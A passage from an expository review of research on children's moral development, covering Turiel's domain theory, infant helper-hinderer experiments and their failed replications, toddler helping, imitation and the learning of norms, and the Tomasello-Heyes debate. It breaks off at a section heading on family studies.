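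None of this casts doubt on the core cases. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry by Dahl and Srinivasan cites a cross-cultural study by Yazdi and colleagues (2026) for the claim that most children everywhere think unprovoked violence is wrong. Shweder's participants agreed about the dog. Dahl and Srinivasan add that children in different cultures disagree about using force when an authority orders it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that judgements about harm never depend on authority. The evidence supports Turiel's claim that people share a concern with harm, but it gives weaker support to his further claim that people treat as moral only what they think harmful or unjust.

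### Several explanations for the same answers

Turiel proposes that a child can work out that hitting is wrong without being told. For example, a girl might see one child push another off a swing and hit him. She connects the victim's pain with pain she has felt herself, and considers whether the attacker had a good enough reason. She then imagines the same scene without the blow, judges it better, and infers that people ought not to hit each other.

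The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds gaps in this sequence. Turiel doesn't explain how the child knows which reasons are good enough, or why she prefers the scene in which a stranger is unhurt. Her judgment that "it would be better if he were unhurt" also doesn't logically imply that "people ought not to hit". She needs a further premise, which might come from her parents, her feelings or her evolved nature.

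The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that children learn rules from the people around them, and that rules against upsetting acts acquire a special status because of the emotion. If so, rules against other upsetting acts should have the same status. Nichols described a dinner guest who spits in his water before drinking it, and found that people tended to think this wrong even if the host allowed it. When Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment, they asked whether the spitting had affected anyone badly, and 71% of participants said it had affected the other guests. Those participants were more likely than the others to say that the host's permission made no difference. Royzman's group think perceived harm explains the judgments, but they are nativists rather than constructivists, because they suggest that humans have an evolved prohibition on harming others.

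All three accounts predict that a four-year-old will say hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. By that age she has probably also heard adults say that hitting hurts, as the mothers in Dahl's recordings often did when they gave a reason. An interview at that age therefore can't show whether a child who says "it hurts her" worked this out on the playground or heard it many times from her mother.

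Haidt questions whether the reasons people give have much to do with their judgements. In his social intuitionist account, a fast, automatic and mostly emotional reaction produces the judgement, and the person then looks for reasons to justify it. Deliberation can occasionally override the reaction, but it plays little part in everyday judgements. If he is right, psychologists who have coded children's reasons for half a century have learned much more about how children defend their views than about how they form them.

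Killen and Smetana reply that the direct evidence for this account is limited, relies on bizarre cases such as incest and eating one's dog, and includes very little from children. They add that a judgement can become automatic through use. An adult who instantly condemns cheating may have argued about it at length when she was eight, just as a fluent reader once sounded out each letter. People also sometimes agonise over moral decisions, which is hard to explain if they are only justifying a reaction they have already had.

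Interviews alone cannot settle this argument. A child's consistent answers across changed circumstances show that she can use a distinction she may never have heard anyone state, which is hard to dismiss as an excuse made up afterwards. But intuition could be just as sensitive to harm as reasoning is. To separate the two, researchers would need experiments that interfere with emotion or with time to think, or studies of people whose emotional responses differ, such as psychopaths, who have also been asked Turiel's questions.

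### From answers to actions

Piaget acknowledged that he was investigating moral judgement, not behaviour or sentiments, and that readers would find no direct analysis of how children act at home or at school. Interviews about sharing would have been a poor way to predict how the youngest children in the Boston sticker experiment behaved.

Part of the mismatch between what children say about hitting and what they do comes from comparing a simple story with a complicated event. In the story, one child hits another for no reason, while on the playground the victim may have hit first the day before, the two may be friends, or the blow may have been half a joke. A child who hits on the playground might believe that hitting is wrong but consider this case an exception, or she might know it is wrong and do it anyway. Turiel argued that researchers need to match the hypothetical and real situations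 before comparing them, and to ask children how they understood the real event. For a dispute over a toy truck, that means watching the dispute first and interviewing both children afterwards.

<!-- Note for the editor: the samples and results of Yazdi and colleagues (2026) are missing from this section. The researcher's note says the journal page was refused and leaves it to you whether the refusal also covers Yazdi's 2022 thesis, an earlier version of the study. No decision was recorded, so nothing from the thesis is used; the only mention of the study rests on the Open Encyclopedia entry. -->

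## Experiments on concern for others in the first two years

By the time children can answer Turiel's questions, they have heard adults say for years that hitting hurts. Psychologists who want to know what children start with therefore study babies, who have had far less instruction. Some researchers test whether babies prefer individuals who help others over those who hinder them. Others watch what babies do when someone nearby is upset or needs help.

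### The nativist case

Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom are the best-known defenders of the view that babies have a moral sense. Their argument starts from evolution. Human beings survive by cooperating, and anyone who cooperates needs to tell good partners from bad ones, preferably before being cheated. If this was true for most of human history, then the ability to size up other people might appear very early, without teaching. In 2007 they described the capacity to evaluate individuals by their social interactions as "universal and unlearned", and Hamlin later wrote of an innate moral core. (Some nativists also argue that children hear too little to learn moral rules from adults.)

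In *Just Babies* (2013), Bloom credits babies with compassion, some ability to tell kind acts from cruel ones, and a rudimentary sense of fairness and justice, but not with a complete morality. He also thinks that people are naturally indifferent or even hostile to strangers, and that it takes reason and culture to extend concern to them.

### The hill experiment

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom published their main evidence in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007). A baby watched a small stage with a green hill on it. A wooden block with large eyes, the climber, tried twice to get up the hill and slid back each time. On the third attempt, either a second block, the helper, pushed the climber to the top from below, or a third block, the hinderer, pushed it to the bottom from above. The baby saw the two events in turn until it lost interest. An experimenter then offered the baby the helper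 and the hinderer, and noted which one it reached for.

All 12 six-month-olds reached for the helper, as did 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds. If the babies had been choosing at random, all 12 six-month-olds would have chosen the helper in only about one of every 4,000 runs of the experiment.

To check whether the babies just liked things that push upwards, the researchers showed other babies a climber that had no eyes and never moved by itself, so that it looked like an object rather than someone with a goal. The other blocks pushed it up or down as before, and these babies showed no reliable preference between them. In a further experiment, babies preferred the helper to a neutral block that didn't interact with the climber, and preferred the neutral block to the hinderer. They seemed both drawn to the helper and put off by the hinderer.

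Hamlin and her colleagues extended the result with puppets. A puppet might need help opening a box or getting back a ball it had dropped. At eight months, babies preferred a puppet that tried and failed to help over one that tried and failed to hinder. They also preferred a puppet that treated a previous hinderer badly over one that helped the hinderer, which is hard to explain as a simple liking for pleasant behaviour. Across the hill, box and ball scenarios, Hamlin counted 179 of 215 babies (83%) who chose the helper.

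### The bouncing objection

The climber bounced up and down when it reached the top of the hill, but not when it ended up at the bottom. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, suggested that babies enjoyed the bouncing and reached for whichever block they had seen just before it. They also suggested that babies disliked the collision between two blocks, which happened in both events.

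They tested this with 48 ten-month-olds in three groups of 16. When the climber bounced only at the top, 12 of the 16 babies chose the helper. When it bounced only at the bottom, after the hinderer had pushed it down, 12 chose the hinderer. When it bounced in both places, eight chose each one. In another experiment the climber did not bounce at all, and seven of eight babies preferred a neutral block to the helper.

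The groups were small, but the pattern is what one would expect if the bounce mattered and the helping did not. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the important difference was the climber's eyes. They pointed up the hill in the 2007 experiment but could roll about in Scarf's version, so a baby might not have realised that the climber wanted to reach the top, and without that goal nobody was helping it. When Hamlin set the bounce against the gaze, the babies' choices depended on whether the climber looked at its goal. The reply is reasonable, although it makes the effect look more delicate than the original results suggested.

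### Other laboratories try it

In *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015) in Budapest ran the box scenario twice with nine-month-olds and found no clear preference for the helper. The first team followed the published method, and 15 of 24 babies chose the helper, which could easily be chance. A second team followed detailed advice from Hamlin, including the stickers on the curtain and the script for presenting the puppets, and 12 of 24 babies chose the helper.

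*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020), a later study from the same laboratory, used animations made by Hamlin's team to test the hill scenario. The researchers sent Hamlin recordings of their pilot sessions and began the real experiment only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough. Sixteen of 32 infants chose the helper. Brandon Woo and Hamlin had used the same animations in their own laboratory and found that 23 of 32 infants did.

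Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined 26 published and unpublished studies in a 2018 meta-analysis. Overall, 68% of infants chose the prosocial character. The figure fell to 64% after Margoni and Surian corrected for researchers' tendency to publish positive results more often than failures. They also found that Hamlin and her collaborators tended to get larger effects than independent laboratories. Her team may be better at keeping babies calm and attentive, or some feature of its procedure may push babies towards the helper without anyone noticing.

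*Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), co-authored by Hamlin, reports the largest test so far. Across 37 laboratories, researchers tested 1,018 babies on the hill scenario and analysed data from 567 of them, aged between about five and a half and ten and a half months. Of the babies who saw a climber with a goal, 49.34% chose the helper. Other babies saw the blocks push an inanimate object, and 55.85% of them chose the block that pushed it up. Neither figure differs reliably from the 50% expected by chance.

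This is strong evidence against the original finding. If 64% of babies truly reached for the helper, that would almost certainly have shown up, even with the babies divided between two conditions. It is no longer reasonable to say that most babies under a year old reach for the helper in this procedure, or to cite the 2007 experiment as proof.

Babies may be able to tell a helper from a hinderer even if they don't reach for the helper more often. Reaching is a crude measure, since a baby may understand what it saw and still grab the nearer or brighter toy. In the second Budapest box study, 17 of the 24 babies took whichever puppet was on their right. Nearly half of the babies in the 37-laboratory study were left out of the analysis, and the rest watched a video instead of a live show, although Margoni and Surian had found no difference between the two formats. The ball scenario might also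 reveal a preference where the hill scenario does not.

Any one of these explanations could be right. But the nativists had claimed that the capacity was universal, and had reported it in five out of six babies across three different shows. A preference that appears only with certain puppets and certain experimenters supports that claim much more weakly.

### Where babies look

Two studies from 2026 measured where babies looked and for how long. Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, showed 24 babies the ball scenario over video calls. A bear dropped its ball, and one rabbit always rolled it back while another always ran off with it. Both rabbits then appeared on screen for 30 seconds. The babies looked at the helper for an average of 10.1 seconds and at the hinderer for 6.6 seconds, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

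This result is clear, but it comes from the research group that tends to find larger effects, and babies may look at a puppet without approving of it. Scarf and colleagues had already objected that the ball and box scenarios, like the hill scenario, contain eye-catching events that might explain babies' choices.

The preference also weakened when a character behaved inconsistently. In a second experiment, one rabbit behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite once. Only 27 of 48 babies looked longer at the rabbit that had helped more overall, and the two main statistical analyses gave conflicting results on whether there was any preference. The babies did not seem to notice the change in behaviour. When the inconsistent act came first, they showed no sign of a preference. Real people are inconsistent far more often than this, so a baby who could judge only perfectly consistent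 characters would get little use out of the ability.

Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, asked what babies conclude when they see someone help. Babies might conclude that the helper is kind and so will help anybody, or that it cares about the particular individual it helped.

Babies tend to look longer at events they do not expect. In the first experiment, 52 infants aged 14 to 15 months watched one character try to push a boulder up a hill while a second character helped and a third hindered. The infants then saw the character who had been pushing the boulder stuck behind a wall. They looked for 20.9 seconds when the hinderer moved the wall and for 17.2 seconds when the helper did, as if they had expected the helper to go on helping. In the second experiment, a new character was stuck behind the wall, and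 the difference disappeared (19.4 and 19.6 seconds).

The second result alone might only mean that an extra character confused the infants. A third experiment tested whether they expected the helper to choose its old companion over a newcomer, and there was no sign that they did. In the fourth, a helper assisted three characters equally often, but chose B over A and C over B when both needed help. The infants then saw it choose between A and C, a pair they had never seen together. Pepe and colleagues conclude that infants can use such choices to work out whom a helper cares about most.

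If they are right, infants understand more about helping than the failed replications suggest, but not quite what the nativists proposed. Infants would know who looks after whom, which is useful when they are small and dependent. That knowledge is closer to a sense of loyalty than to a judgement that someone is good. The question is still open, and Woo and colleagues cite other studies in which infants did seem to apply their expectations to new individuals.

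### Crying and concern

A baby's reactions to another person's distress may be better evidence of concern than its preferences between puppets. In a 1976 experiment, Abraham Sagi and Martin Hoffman played recordings to newborns a day or two old. The babies cried more at another newborn's cry than at a synthetic cry of the same loudness, so noise alone could not explain the reaction. Hoffman saw this crying as an early form of empathy.

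Ted Ruffman, Ben Lorimer and Damian Scarf dispute the claim that babies cry out of empathy when they hear another baby cry in *Do Infants Really Experience Emotional Contagion?* (2017). A real cry may simply be more unpleasant to hear than an artificial one, and the baby may be crying from its own discomfort. Researchers can't tell from the crying alone whether the baby feels empathy.

Concern is easier to recognise in slightly older babies, because it looks different from being upset. A concerned baby stops playing, frowns and looks from its mother's face to her sore finger, rather than bursting into tears and needing comfort itself. Ronit Roth-Hanania, Maayan Davidov and Carolyn Zahn-Waxler followed infants from eight to sixteen months and recorded their responses when their mothers pretended to be hurt and when another baby was distressed. At eight and ten months the infants already showed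 moderate concern and made some effort to work out what was wrong, and they seldom became distressed themselves. They rarely tried to comfort anyone until the second year. Infants who showed more concern early on tended to do more for others later.

Hoffman thought that babies in their first year could feel little more than their own distress, because they could not yet separate themselves from other people. These observations count against this view, but they depend on how observers interpret babies' expressions, and a frown may show puzzlement rather than sympathy. The link with later comforting makes sympathy more likely, though a generally sociable baby might score well on both early concern and later comforting.

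### Helping without being asked

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello reported that toddlers help strangers. In their experiments, an adult hanging up washing dropped a peg and couldn't reach it, or walked into a closed cupboard with his arms full of magazines. Of the 24 eighteen-month-olds they tested, 22 helped at least once, usually within seconds and before the adult had looked at them or asked. In a control version, the adult threw the peg down on purpose, and children were much less likely to hand it back. So they were responding to what he was trying to do, not just returning objects for fun. Three young chimpanzees raised by humans also fetched things that were out of reach, which Warneken and Tomasello took as a sign that the tendency has roots older than human culture.

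These tasks require almost no sacrifice from the child. Margarita Svetlova, Sara Nichols and Celia Brownell (2010) found that eighteen-month-olds readily helped an adult complete an action but needed many more hints before helping when she was cold or sad. The children found it hardest to help when they had to give up something of their own, so an eighteen-month-old who grabs a truck from another child might well still pick up a peg for a stranger.

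Warneken and Tomasello then asked whether rewards explained the helping. In an experiment published in 2008, twenty-month-olds helped an adult several times. Some received a small cube they could use to operate an attractive toy, some received praise and some received nothing. In a second round, no child received anything. The children who had earned cubes now helped about half the time, while those who had received nothing helped nearly nine times in ten. Praise made little difference.

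Warneken and Tomasello concluded that the children already wanted to help, and that rewards gave them a different reason, which disappeared when the rewards stopped. If toddlers helped only for what they could get, rewards should have strengthened the habit. The groups were small, and losing an expected treat may also have discouraged some children from helping. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any theory that toddlers' helping is a habit built up by rewards.

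### Encouragement at home

Parents ask one-year-olds for help ("Can you give that to Daddy?") and clap when they give it, but seldom offer material rewards. In *The Developing Social Context of Infant Helping in Two U.S. Samples* (2015), Dahl found that many American parents said their child first helped before turning one, and that relatives often encouraged, thanked and praised the child for helping. Toddlers may therefore have had months of practice before they take part in Warneken's experiments, in which a stranger fumbles a task.

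In 2017, Dahl and colleagues tested the effect of encouragement on helping in 69 infants aged 13 to 18 months. An adult encouraged and praised half of them during simple helping tasks. Among infants under 15 months, the encouraged infants helped twice as often as the others and continued to help more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Older infants helped at about the same rate with or without it.

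The findings on age may explain why two research groups disagree. Warneken and Tomasello reported in 2013 that two-year-olds helped just as much when their parents were out of the room as when their parents encouraged them. Encouragement may matter most while helping is new and become unnecessary once a child understands what to do. If so, a study of only older toddlers would find spontaneous helping but miss how it began. Dahl's experiment does not show that encouragement creates the motive to help, though, because it may just teach a baby who already wants to take part what to do with a dropped peg.

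A separate finding casts doubt on Dahl and Killen's suggestion that one-year-olds only want to join in. Robert Hepach, Amrisha Vaish and Tomasello (2012) measured the pupils of two-year-olds, which widen with arousal, while an adult needed help. The children became calmer whether they helped or someone else did. A child who only wanted to join in should have been disappointed when someone else helped. By the age of two, at least some children seem to care whether the person gets what he needs, although this does not settle what one-year-olds want.

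### How much do babies start with?

The word "unlearned" is the hardest part of the 2007 claim to defend. Dahl and Killen's objection to nativism applies because by six months a baby has had enough care to learn that some people make things better. Even if every baby had preferred the helper, they could have learned to do so. The preference would not have amounted to a moral judgement either, since a baby could like the helper as a useful ally without thinking that the hinderer did anything wrong.

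Babies' own behaviour is better evidence. Many babies appear concerned about a distressed person before they can do much to help, and toddlers help strangers without being rewarded. These children do not look much like Xunzi's beginner, who starts out with nothing but a love of profit. The philosophers who thought that moral training must build on something already in the learner were probably right.

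On this evidence, babies bring to moral learning an interest in other people's goals and feelings and some willingness to act on it. Adults strengthen that willingness very early, so nobody yet knows how much of it would develop without them. None of these experiments shows that a child under two has an idea of what people ought to do. A toddler can be sorry that a girl is crying over her truck without knowing there is a rule against taking it.

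## Experiments on imitation and the learning of norms

Breaking most of a community's rules doesn't make anyone cry, so a toddler can't learn them by seeing another child's distress and has to learn them from other people. To study how, psychologists have an adult do something in front of a child, then record what the child copies and, in later experiments, what the child insists that others do.

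### Copying an adult who hits

In 1961, Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross tested 72 children at Stanford University's nursery school. Some watched an adult punch an inflatable clown called a Bobo doll, hit it with a mallet and kick it. Others watched an adult play quietly with construction toys, and the rest saw neither. An experimenter then annoyed each child slightly by taking away some attractive toys, after which the child spent twenty minutes in a room with a Bobo doll. Children who had seen the attack repeated many of the adult's specific blows and phrases, which the other children almost never did.

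Nobody had rewarded the children for hitting the doll, so Bandura argued that they could learn an action just by watching it. In 1965 he showed 66 children a film of a similar attack with one of three endings, in which a second adult gave the attacker sweets and praise, scolded and spanked him, or did not appear. Children who saw the punishment copied him less. But when an experimenter offered juice and stickers for each act they could reproduce, these children reproduced as many as the others, so they had learned the attack but held it back.

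Imitation is a problematic measure of values because a child can know how to do something without being inclined to do it, and can copy it without approving of it. A Bobo doll is also made to be knocked over, so some children in the Bobo doll experiments may have thought that the adult was showing them how to play with it. Children also do not copy good and bad examples equally. In *A Developmental Examination of the Modeling of Aggression and Altruism*, Fawaz (1976) showed 64 preschoolers and fourth-graders both aggressive and altruistic models, and at both ages they imitated the altruistic one more.

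### What adults say and what they give

Researchers soon applied the method to generosity. In *Elicitation of Charitable Behavior in Children* (1966), 120 pupils won gift certificates in a miniature bowling game and could give them to charity. J. Philippe Rushton's 1975 experiment used a similar game to compare the influence of an adult's words with that of the adult's actions. The Dish's *The Kids Are All Righteous* (2014) quotes psychologist Adam Grant's New York Times summary of Rushton's experiment.

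Rushton gave 140 schoolchildren tokens for winning a game, which they could keep or share with a child in poverty. Before playing, each child watched a teacher figure play selfishly or generously and then preach the value of giving, the value of taking, or neither. Children who had seen a selfish adult gave less, whatever the adult said. According to Grant, children who had seen a generous adult gave 85% more than the norm whether the adult preached generosity or didn't preach at all, and 49% more even when the adult preached selfishness.

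When Rushton tested the children again two months later, Grant reports, the most generous were those who had seen the adult give without preaching. They gave 31% more than children who had seen the same generosity and also heard it preached. Perhaps the preaching made giving feel like obedience, much as rewards seemed to weaken toddlers' helping in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment. But the 31% is a rough figure, because Rushton divided the children among six combinations of example and advice, with at most about two dozen in each.

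Talk can also make children more generous. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, appeals to empathy did so whoever delivered them. Talking about how the recipient will feel is close to induction, and may work better than telling children that giving is good.

### An experiment in Boston and Andhra Pradesh

Nearly all the early experiments tested Western children with an adult they didn't know. Blake, Corbit and colleagues (2016), in *Give as I give*, used parents instead, and compared 163 families in Boston with 154 in villages in Andhra Pradesh, India. The children were three to eight years old. Each parent had ten sweets to divide with someone else. While their child watched, some parents followed private instructions to give nine and keep one, and others to give one and keep nine. In a control group, the parents made their choice out of the child's sight. Each child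 then divided ten sweets in private, behind a screen.

Children in both places gave less after watching a stingy parent. Watching a generous parent made a difference only in India, where 43% of the children then gave away more than half their sweets, compared with 7% in the control group. In Boston the figures were 7% and 8%. The Indian children also copied more exactly, with 29% giving exactly nine sweets after seeing a parent do so. The two control groups gave similar amounts, so the Indian children were not more generous to begin with.

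The effect of an example also varied with age. In Boston, even three- and four-year-olds gave less after a stingy example. In the Indian villages, neither example reliably affected children under five, so the exact copying there appeared in older children and was not an early habit that they outgrew.

Blake and colleagues suggest that the Boston children already had a rule of splitting equally, and treated an equal split as the most anyone should give. The Indian children may have been more willing to follow their elders, or may have taken whatever a parent did as the way to do the task. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and the communities also differ in wealth and schooling. But it shows that children don't copy a sacrifice just because a parent has made it. In an older American experiment that Blake and colleagues cite, children did give away more than half when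 the generous adult also told them repeatedly that they should.

### Why children copy pointless actions

Sharing sweets leaves a child with fewer, so the child has a motive not to imitate. When children lose almost nothing by copying, they copy more than they need to. In 2005, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a box, using some steps that were useless. When the box was transparent and the steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to skip them, but the children kept doing them. Psychologists call this over-imitation.

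In 2007, Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to stop children from copying the useless steps in an adult's demonstration. They first trained children aged three to five to point out which of an adult's actions on a familiar container were unnecessary, and praised them for getting it right. The children then watched an adult open an unfamiliar puzzle box with some useless steps, and copied those steps anyway. They did so even when they thought the experiment was over and an adult only wanted them to check quickly that the toy was still inside, and even after an explicit warning not to copy anything silly. The copying declined only when the useless step involved an object that was not connected to the box.

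Lyons and his colleagues concluded that children who see an adult act deliberately on an object automatically come to believe that the action helps to make it work. This would explain why children copied unnecessary actions even when warned not to, and why they copied less when the parts of the object were not physically connected. If Lyons and his colleagues are right, over-imitation is a mistake about causes and has little to do with norms.

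Other psychologists, including Harriet Over and Malinda Carpenter, argue that children often copy for social reasons, to be like someone or to get on with them. In their 2009 experiment, five-year-olds who had watched a cartoon in which a group of shapes excluded another shape later imitated an adult more closely than children who had not, a difference that a mistaken belief about a box can't explain.

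A third explanation is that the child infers "this is how it is done". Ben Kenward, Markus Karlsson and Joanna Persson (2011) asked five-year-olds whether each step was needed to reach the goal. Most said that a useful step was necessary, but most did not say this of an equivalent useless step. Kenward (2012) then had 48 three- and five-year-olds watch a demonstration alongside a puppet. When the puppet left out the useless step, most of the children protested, some of them even after the puppet had reached the goal. If they had believed the step made the box work, the puppet's success should have changed their minds.

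Kenward's explanation is the most convincing of the three for transparent boxes, though a child may well have more than one reason to copy. The explanation also fits a finding cited by Blake and colleagues, that children imitate more exactly when the demonstrator says "Everyone does it like this" than when she says she is going to make a necklace.

### From copying to correcting

Protest is more informative than imitation, because a child who corrects someone else is treating an action as a standard for other people too. Hannes Rakoczy, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed this in 2008 with made-up games. In one, an adult taught the child "daxing", pushing a block across a board with a stick. A puppet then announced that it would dax, but tilted the board to make the block slide. In the control version, the puppet also tilted the board but didn't claim to be playing the game, so it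 wasn't making a mistake.

Both two- and three-year-olds objected more when the puppet was supposed to be daxing. The three-year-olds more often phrased their objection as a rule, telling the puppet that it doesn't go like that. The control version rules out the idea that children simply dislike seeing an action they didn't expect.

In a 2016 study by Marco Schmidt, Lucas Butler, Julia Heinz and Michael Tomasello, an adult took odds and ends out of a bag and did something with them once, on purpose, without naming a game or saying this was the right way. When a puppet later did something different with the same objects, three-year-olds often protested, as if the adult had established a rule. They protested much less when the adult's action had looked accidental. Schmidt and his colleagues called the children "promiscuous" in inferring norms.

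These children quickly inferred a rule about the objects when none existed, and the rule they imagined was at most a convention. Learning that a block goes a certain way does not teach a child to care whether someone is hurt. Some evidence suggests that three-year-olds already treat conventions and harm differently. In a 2012 experiment by Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, they protested more about breaches of a game's rules when the puppet breaking them belonged to their own group, but they protested about harm to someone's belongings whichever group the puppet came from. This fits the answers that slightly older children give in Turiel's interviews.

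### From "you and I" to "we"

Tomasello has built these findings into a theory of how morality develops, mainly in *A Natural History of Human Morality* (2016) and *Becoming Human* (2019). He starts from shared intentionality, the ability to pursue a goal with another person when both know they are pursuing it together. Around their first birthday, infants begin to look at things with other people and play simple two-person games. Suppose a girl and her father carry a basket, each holding one handle. She can see that the job needs both of them and that they could swap ends. In Tomasello's view, this gives her an early sense that partners are equals, and that what each ought to do depends on the role and not on who fills it.

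By about three, children treat a joint activity as a commitment. In experiments by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues, three-year-olds who had agreed to play with an adult were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving before going off to something more attractive. Working together also affects how children share. Katharina Hamann and colleagues (2011) had pairs of children pull on ropes to get toys, with one child receiving three toys and the other receiving one. Three-year-olds evened up the toys more often if they had pulled together than if the toys had already been there. Chimpanzees' sharing did not depend on whether they had collaborated.

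Tomasello argues that at around the same age, a child's sense of "we" expands from two partners to a whole group. She now sees a practice as how we do things here, not only as something she and a partner agreed on, and she thinks any member of the group may correct any other. His main evidence is the puppet experiments. Eventually she applies the same standards to herself when she is alone, which is close to Adam Smith's idea of an imagined spectator.

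The theory explains why a child would correct a puppet that has done her no harm, but it explains less well why some of the group's norms come to seem binding whatever the group decides. Tomasello answers that norms about harm and fairness draw on the earlier respect between partners, while conventions don't. The sharing experiment supports the first part of this claim, but nobody has followed the same children from one step to the next to see whether those who collaborate more become more attached to fairness.

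### Whom children copy

Children follow some adults more readily than others. In *Content of preachings and power of the model/preacher*, competent adults and a future teacher at the school made children more generous, but school principals did not. Children tended to react against an incompetent adult's example. They may follow a future teacher partly out of prudence, since that teacher will have power over them.

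The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed in 2009 that learners also check whether people act on what they say. Anyone can claim that a mushroom is safe, but a person who eats it probably believes the claim. Henrich calls such acts credibility-enhancing displays, meaning acts that would harm or burden anyone who didn't hold the belief they express. Learners who insist on seeing them are harder to deceive. On this account, a child has reason to doubt a parent's praise of charity if the parent never gives.

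Rushton's results fit Henrich's proposal well, since the adult's giving influenced children more than the adult's words. The Boston results fit it less well, because children readily copied parents who kept nine sweets out of ten but ignored those who gave nine away, which was the greater sacrifice. Those parents weren't backing up a stated belief, though, and the experimenters supplied the sweets, so the sacrifice was small. Even so, Henrich's account is about what makes a teacher believable, and a child can believe that her mother values generosity and still prefer to keep the sweets.

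### Learning from people and learning about them

In *Is Morality a Gadget?* (2019), the Oxford psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that research on moral development confuses learning from other people with learning about them. A child learns from someone when that person's knowledge causes her to have similar knowledge, and about someone when that person is only the subject matter. In Heyes's examples, a child can't learn to read aloud by listening to people who can't read, because their speech won't match the print, but she could learn to recognise faces by looking at people who can't recognise anybody. Only learning from others passes on what an earlier generation knew and so allows moral beliefs to evolve culturally.

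Children can learn norms from adults who aren't trying to teach them. Heyes describes adults as leaking their morality through their emotional reactions. If a boy grabs a truck and his grandmother winces because she thinks grabbing is wrong, he is learning the norm from her. Adults also reveal their morality in how they talk. Heyes cites a study by Lisa Chalik and Marjorie Rhodes of parents looking at a picture book with their four-year-olds. The parents said equally often that people should help members of their own group and members of another group, but they mentioned fairness more when explaining why people should help their own.

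By this definition, the three-year-olds who watched the adult with the odds and ends learned nothing from her about norms, because she had no rule to pass on and they made one up themselves.

Heyes has argued since 2018 that imitation, language and the ability to understand other minds are "cognitive gadgets", which children build from simpler inherited abilities through contact with people who already have them. In the 2019 paper, she says she has not established whether morality is a gadget too. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2024), she goes further and argues that people comply with norms and enforce them partly through ordinary learning processes found in many species, and that explicit thinking about norms is culturally inherited. If so, children learn from adults both the rules and how to think in terms of rules.

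### Testing Heyes against Tomasello

Tomasello agrees with Heyes that children learn their group's particular norms from other people. Unlike her, he thinks humans evolved special capacities for joining a "we", which appear early wherever children have a normal social life. Heyes, like Dahl and Killen, thinks psychologists have been too quick to call early abilities innate.

Helping is the best behavior for comparing these accounts. Warneken and Tomasello (2013), in *Parental Presence and Encouragement Do Not Influence Helping in Young Children*, found that two-year-olds needed no prompting from a parent. Callaghan and Corbit, in *Early prosocial development across cultures*, describe research in Germany, Brazil and India. Parents there had different goals and methods, but children began to help at similar ages and helped about as much. If helping depended heavily on how adults train children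 to do it, these children should have differed more. Heyes could reply that adults everywhere smile at a helpful baby, which is hard to rule out. Dahl's experiment also showed that encouragement affects the youngest helpers.

A second disagreement is about how much infants understand about other people's intentions. In an experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, an adult tried to hang a loop of string on a hook but dropped it. Infants copy completed actions more than accidental ones, and many psychologists take this to mean that they recognise the adult's aim. In 2006, Heyes and two colleagues found a simpler explanation, which was that infants responded to how much the demonstration revealed about the objects, such as whether the string touched the hook before it fell. This weakens one piece of evidence for early shared intentionality, though it less easily explains why toddlers fetch a dropped peg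 but ignore a thrown one.

Heyes also argues that simple reward learning can establish lasting habits. Her example is a father who praises his daughter for sharing her toys. The girl may keep sharing after he leaves the room, just as rats and pigeons often keep doing what once earned them food long after the food stops, especially if it came only some of the time. The father's praise is also irregular, because he isn't always there, and other adults and pleased playmates reward her sharing too.

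Heyes's argument works for habits, but it doesn't explain why rewarded toddlers in Warneken and Tomasello's 2008 experiment later helped less than unrewarded ones. She concedes that a habit of sharing is not a general norm of sharing, and that children may need something more sophisticated to learn the norm.

The two theories are hardest to separate in the experiments where children correct puppets. The three-year-olds in these experiments can talk, and have heard adults say "we don't do that" for much of their lives. They might have an evolved readiness to see rules, or they might have picked up the habit from adults who often talk about rules. To tell which, researchers would have to compare children who hear very different amounts of such talk but are otherwise alike. For now, Tomasello has the stronger explanation of why toddlers help, but the question of how they learn norms is unresolved.

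### How long an example lasts

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and the child had little to lose by following the adult's example. Rushton tested children again after two months, an unusually long delay, but they were playing a game they had played before. They may have remembered what people do in that game without becoming more generous at home. A child who corrects a puppet for tilting a board also has nothing to lose, so her correction doesn't show that she would object if her best friend cheated.

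*Learned Generosity?*, a field experiment with nearly 150 children aged three to five and their parents, found that children who saw what an adult gave moved their own choice towards it, unless they had already chosen an equal split. But when the researchers measured parents and children separately, generous parents did not have more generous children. Either years of parental example had not yet had much lasting effect at that age, or a single choice in a game is too crude a measure to detect one.

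Modelling may matter least for kindness that children show readily. In *The effects of prosocial modeling on young children’s nurturing*, most children looked after a child who was pretending to be ill, whether or not they had first watched an adult do so. Those who had also seen an adult be affectionate were more nurturing in general, but showed almost no affection themselves.

A child's existing moral commitments may be harder to change than a choice about tokens. Rottman (2020) still called it an open question how receptive children are when adults try to change such commitments. An adult might, for example, use a storybook to try to persuade a child who favours equal shares that the hardest worker deserves more.

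## Studies of families, twins, adoption and institutional care

Parents spend years correcting, comforting and arguing with a child, far longer than the hour a child spends in an experiment with tokens or sweets. Psychologists have followed families over those years to see whose children come to care about others and keep rules when no one is watching. But a link between a kind mother and a kind child, or between harsh punishment and aggression, could have several causes.

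### How a telling-off could become a conscience

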